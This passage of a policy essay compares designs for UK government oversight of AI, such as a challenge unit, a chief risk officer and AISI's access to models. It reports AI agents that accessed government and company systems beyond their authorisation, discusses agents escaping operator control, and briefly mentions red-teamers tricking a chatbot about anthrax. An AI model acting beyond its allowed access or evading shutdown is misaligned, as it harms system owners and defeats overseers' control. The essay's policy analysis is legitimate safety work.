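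AISI's staff have the technical knowledge a critic would need. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax, using their own algorithm when it refused. Few departments could do that. But this skill doesn't help anyone judge whether a benefits clerk will really read several hundred drafts a day, so a unit would also need people who understand benefits offices. It probably couldn't be completely neutral, because many of the best testers used to work for the companies whose models they test.

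The weakest premise is that ministers would listen. Lord Harris told the committee that work on national resilience got done under Oliver Letwin and David Lidington, two Cabinet Office ministers who were determined and senior enough for their colleagues to respect them. That makes a unit's influence depend on who holds a particular post. Ministers have also already passed up a chance to create something quite like a challenge unit for extreme risks, including those from AI.

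### The chief risk officer

The philosopher Toby Ord wanted the government to appoint a chief risk officer, as many large companies do. In *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (2021), he adapted the three lines of risk management to "extreme risks", meaning high-impact threats that could reach the whole world. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience adopted the plan in *Future Proof* and campaigned for it.

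The first line would be eight small units inside departments, each with two to six officials, and one unit would deal with AI. The second line would be the chief risk officer and a supporting office, and the third would be an independent National Extreme Risks Institute with 13 staff. Ord put the total cost at £8.26 million a year, about an eighth of what AISI now spends. Half the money would pay for the three lines, and the other half would fund the officer's first changes.

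The officer would check whether each department's plans were good enough and hold ministers to account for them, but she wouldn't own the risks or write the plans. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* compares her to a conductor, who isn't expected to play the solos. In these respects she would be close to a challenge-only unit.

But she would also have the power to assign a risk to a minister. The institute would look for risks that no minister was clearly responsible for. If it reported that nobody was preparing for an AI agent that escapes control, for example, the officer could give a minister that job. This is a good way to deal with the problem that a unit can't challenge a proposal nobody has made. However, the officer would also have to implement the institute's recommendations, which could easily turn into making policy.

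A House of Lords committee recommended a chief risk officer in December 2021, as Wired-Gov reported. The following month, Alex Chisholm, then the civil service's chief operating officer, told MPs that a government-wide risk role could blur lines of accountability, according to Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*. His concern was reasonable, because the prime minister normally decides what each minister is responsible for, and a minister whose plan fails could say that the officer had approved it. Ord could reply that nobody is accountable for some extreme risks, so the role could not blur accountability for them. That reply is more convincing for escaped AI agents than for flu, which the health department was already responsible for.

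The UK government chose milder measures. It told the Lords committee that a Treasury team was leading its work on risk management, and it then created a Head of Resilience. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience complained in its *Response to the UK Government’s National Resilience Framework* that the new framework didn't mention a chief risk officer and that the people who owned risks were still not separate enough from those who oversaw them. The Institute for Government also wanted three lines, in a modified form. According to Civil Service World's *Government needs ‘fundamental culture change’ to risk management after Covid*, the Institute would have left day-to-day risk with departments and made their permanent secretaries explicitly responsible for contingency planning. James Ginns of the Centre told parliament in 2023 that the government still had no chief risk officer, and he argued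 for one again in the New Statesman in 2024.

Money can't have been the main obstacle at £8 million a year. Ministers may have disliked giving an official authority over them. The Canberra Times' *A national chief risk officer could be government's lifeguard on duty*, which argues for a similar post in Australia, expects ministers there to resist for that reason. The post might not have carried much influence anyway. In BCG's *The Public Sector Needs to Fully Embrace Strategic Risk*, a former government chief risk officer says that she and her team were left out of strategic planning and saw only the final strategy. This is one anonymous interview, but a challenge unit without a right to early drafts would be in the same position.

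### A department proposes AI agents for benefit claims

The benefits agent suits a challenge-only unit best, because there is a plan to challenge and a minister who has to defend it. Suppose the unit finds that only 100 of the agent's 10,000 trials included a forged document, and that the agent caught all 100. An agent that misses 3% of forgeries would still have about a 5% chance of catching 100 in a row (0.97^100 ≈ 0.048), so the test can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 3%. If fraudsters sent in 20,000 forged documents a year, a 3% failure rate would mean 600 successful frauds. The real number could be higher, because fraudsters change their methods after failed attempts, and the trials didn't include forgeries adapted in this way.

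Ministers can follow that arithmetic without knowing how the model works. The unit would leave the policy to the department, which could respond with more trials, a limit on what the agent may pay, or a human check on large claims. The unit could also ask AISI to write more convincing forgeries.

The unit would miss agents that never come before cabinet. A department might add one to an existing software contract and treat it as routine, much as American agencies can describe a rule as minor to avoid review. The unit would also miss changes made after cabinet approved an agent. If the supplier replaced the model a year later, the old test results might no longer apply, but the department wouldn't have to write a new paper. The unit could guard against this by objecting at the start if the plan didn't provide for retesting.

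Because a challenge-only unit reads every department's papers, it might be the first to notice that several departments rely on the same model, and it could warn ministers each time. But it couldn't propose a common rule for those departments, and no single department would have much reason to propose one.

### Nobody has a plan for an escaped agent

An AI agent escapes control if it does things its operators didn't intend and they can't promptly stop it. It might break into other computers and keep working from there after its operators try to shut it down. Milder incidents have already happened. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that an OpenAI agent looking for information about spending on medicines accessed parts of an Australian government website that it wasn't authorised to see. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* describes a more serious case,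 in which OpenAI's models got into the production database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The British government knew about this risk well before those disclosures. In February 2026, Jarvis told parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the science ministry's AI risk register included scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) had also warned of the danger in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, and argued that emergency plans could reduce it. Two months later, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience reported that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" (quoted in Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

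Even so, no minister seems to have taken a plan for an escaped agent to cabinet before Narayan promised in October 2026 to develop one. Under a strict challenge-only mandate, the unit could have raised the subject only if a related paper came to it for comment. It might, for example, have asked whether the government's cyber security bill would cover an attack by an agent that nobody was controlling.

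The unit would have been much more useful once Narayan had plans to announce. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, told ITPro that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that a duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not to the AI companies. These are good examples of challenge because Polo found specific gaps without drafting a bill. A unit inside government could have made the same points before the speech, when the minister could have changed it more easily.

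### A new model is due in days

Suppose an American company tells the government on a Thursday that it will release a much more capable model on Monday. No department has proposed the release and the company doesn't need cabinet's permission, so a right to see drafts for ten working days is no use. In his October speech, Narayan told companies "do not release the system" if they couldn't adequately control the risks, but he couldn't order them to stop.

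The unit could ask AISI what it had found, and explain to ministers by Sunday how confident the testers were and what they hadn't had time to test. It could also ask whether hospitals and water companies needed a warning. This would help ministers prepare, but the release would go ahead. It would be more useful for ministers to decide months earlier what the government would do if AISI found something alarming four days before a release. But the unit would again have to wait for somebody to submit a paper on the subject.

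All of this assumes that AISI has seen the model. In 2026 it sometimes hadn't.

### How AISI lost and regained early access

AISI's early access depends on the companies' consent, and in 2026 it proved less secure than it had seemed in April, when Anthropic decided to share Mythos. In June President Trump announced export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Coleman and Lawrence write in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* that Britain lost access for three weeks and that the controls cut off AISI as well. Anthropic withdrew the models from all its users, including Americans.

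AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in September, but Anthropic didn't give AISI Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the United States had received Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched several more models. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American officials had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official explained that "they're American companies". A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

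On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan said that Britain had retained access to the most powerful models before release and that AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon. Argon is Google's model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that AISI had received the models it missed.

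Three weeks is short for a law but much longer than the four days in the example. A challenge unit that relied on AISI's tests would have had no independent evidence about the new models when ministers wanted it. It could usefully have told ministers that AISI hadn't seen a model, and quoted the company's own tests.

This also weakens the case for giving AISI a legal right to test models before release. Such a right would help if a company were reluctant, but a company whose own government had asked it to wait would have to disobey one government or the other, or might delay its British launch to avoid the choice. Coleman and Lawrence propose instead offering American companies sites and power for data centres in return for guaranteed access. They argue that companies with money invested in Britain would lobby Washington on its behalf. This might work, but a president willing to cut off Anthropic's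 own customers may be hard to lobby.

AISI now has reason to be tactful with Washington as well as the companies. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow louder. Nobody has shown that AISI has softened a finding to protect its access.

### The unit's superiors are promoting AI

Suppose next that the unit works in the prime minister's office, and the prime minister has promised that AI agents will clear the benefits backlog by spring. The unit could still object that 100 forgeries are too few, but its head would have to give this bad news to the people who decide her budget and her next job. Without ordering her to change anything, they could ask whether the paragraph on forgeries was really necessary. After a few conversations like that, her staff might stop writing such paragraphs.

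If the mandate only lets the unit challenge "departments' proposals", the unit may have no right to examine a strategy that the centre wrote. A better mandate would cover every paper that goes to cabinet, whoever wrote it.

AISI is already close to this situation, because it shares the Cabinet Office with the officials who promote AI. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reports that critics of the reorganisation feared it would weaken the focus on safety.

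There is a good case for keeping AISI there anyway. Ministers are more likely to read the work of people they see every week, and much of what AISI learns is too sensitive to publish. It also needs political help. Narayan said that the government had spent weeks working with American officials and AI companies, including at the United Nations and at a gathering hosted by the King in Scotland, to keep AISI's access. He had an interest in claiming credit, but an independent institute would clearly have found it harder to get a minister to raise the matter with Washington.

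The best argument for moving AISI out of government is that outsiders can't see how dependence harms its work. They can read the tests it publishes, but can't tell which ones it decided not to run because the results would have been awkward. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience would therefore put independent scrutiny outside government, in a body modelled on the Climate Change Committee, which parliament created by law and which reports to it. *Future Proof* adds that such an institute should ideally have an endowment, so that ministers can't cut its budget.

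The answer probably depends on what AISI is testing. When it tests a company's model, its superiors' enthusiasm for AI in public services creates only a modest conflict of interest, and AISI needs their help to get access to the model. When it tests the government's own benefits agent, the conflict is direct and access isn't a problem. AISI could therefore stay where it is but also send its results on government systems to an outside body, such as the National Audit Office, which checks departments' spending for parliament. Ord and colleagues suggest widening the office's remit as a cheaper alternative to their institute, though they think it would lack expertise in extreme risks. AISI could supply some of that expertise for AI.

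This would give AISI two reporting lines. Lord Harris told MPs that such an arrangement "never inspires confidence", referring to the government's resilience director, who reported to two senior officials. Ord wanted two lines for his chief risk officer because chief risk officers in companies get much of their authority from reporting to both the chief executive and the usually independent chair of a board committee. These views can be reconciled, because two bosses in the same government may mainly compete for a person's time, while an outside chair can ask why a finding has disappeared.

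### Four designs compared

A challenge-only unit struggles when nobody has made a proposal, and there are at least three ways to deal with that. One is to let the unit put a neglected issue on cabinet's agenda. If nobody had a plan for escaped agents, for example, the unit would write a page saying so, and cabinet would have to either name a minister to produce a plan by a certain date or record its decision not to. The unit wouldn't suggest what the plan should contain. This is a weaker version of the chief risk officer's power to assign risks, and it avoids the constitutional objection because the prime minister and cabinet would still choose the minister.

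Another option is to let the unit make proposals when ministers ask for them, so that it can answer when they ask what it would do instead. But ministers can't ask for proposals about problems they haven't noticed, so this does little for neglected risks. The Central Policy Review Staff's 1982 list of spending cuts also shows how much trouble a small unit can get into by answering a minister's question.

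Coleman and Lawrence want something much stronger. In August 2026 they urged the government to give its AI Taskforce "powers of direction" over departments that hold back British progress in AI. It could, for example, press the energy and housing ministries to speed up grid connections and planning approval for data centres. They would also give it a protected budget, fast approval from ministers and permission to take risks. Lawrence is a former Treasury special adviser, and both write from experience when they say AI policy tends to "trundle along" without this kind of push.

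Their main aim is to secure Britain's access to advanced AI. Safety is part of that, because they regard AISI's expertise as Britain's best bargaining chip and want AISI to develop ways to verify an international agreement to slow AI down. But a department that wants six more months to test its benefits agent would look much as if it were holding back progress. If the Taskforce could overrule it, the people with the strongest reason to hurry would decide how much testing was enough.

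| Situation | Challenge only | Plus a right to raise neglected issues | Plus proposals on request | Taskforce that can direct departments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits agent | Finds the weak test and tells ministers | Can also raise agents that never reach cabinet | Can suggest a safer plan if a minister asks | Can order more tests, or an earlier launch |
| Escaped agent, no plan | Can only comment on related papers | Can make cabinet name a minister or decline openly | Does nothing until a minister asks | Can order a department to write a plan |
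| Model due in days | Explains what AISI has and hasn't found | Could have raised the lack of emergency powers months before | Can draft options over a weekend | Can prepare departments, but can't stop the company |
| Superiors promote AI | Can object, at some risk to itself | Faces the same pressure, including over which issues to raise | May end up writing plans for adoption | Is probably the promoter |

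The right to raise neglected issues looks like the best addition. It would have almost no downside, and it wouldn't make the unit a rival to departments, because the unit wouldn't write competing drafts. A limit of two or three issues a year would stop the unit from filling cabinet's agenda and force it to choose carefully. The department assigned an issue could still submit a weak plan, as the agenda-setter model predicts, but then the unit would have a paper to criticise and ministers could improve it.

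The taskforce would be faster when nobody has a plan, because it could tell a department to write one. That is an advantage if an AI agent has already escaped. For a risk that has been on a register for months, though, cabinet can wait until its next meeting, and the AI Cabinet Committee could probably give the same order. None of the four designs would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. The government would need a law for that, and a unit with a challenge-only mandate couldn't ask for one.
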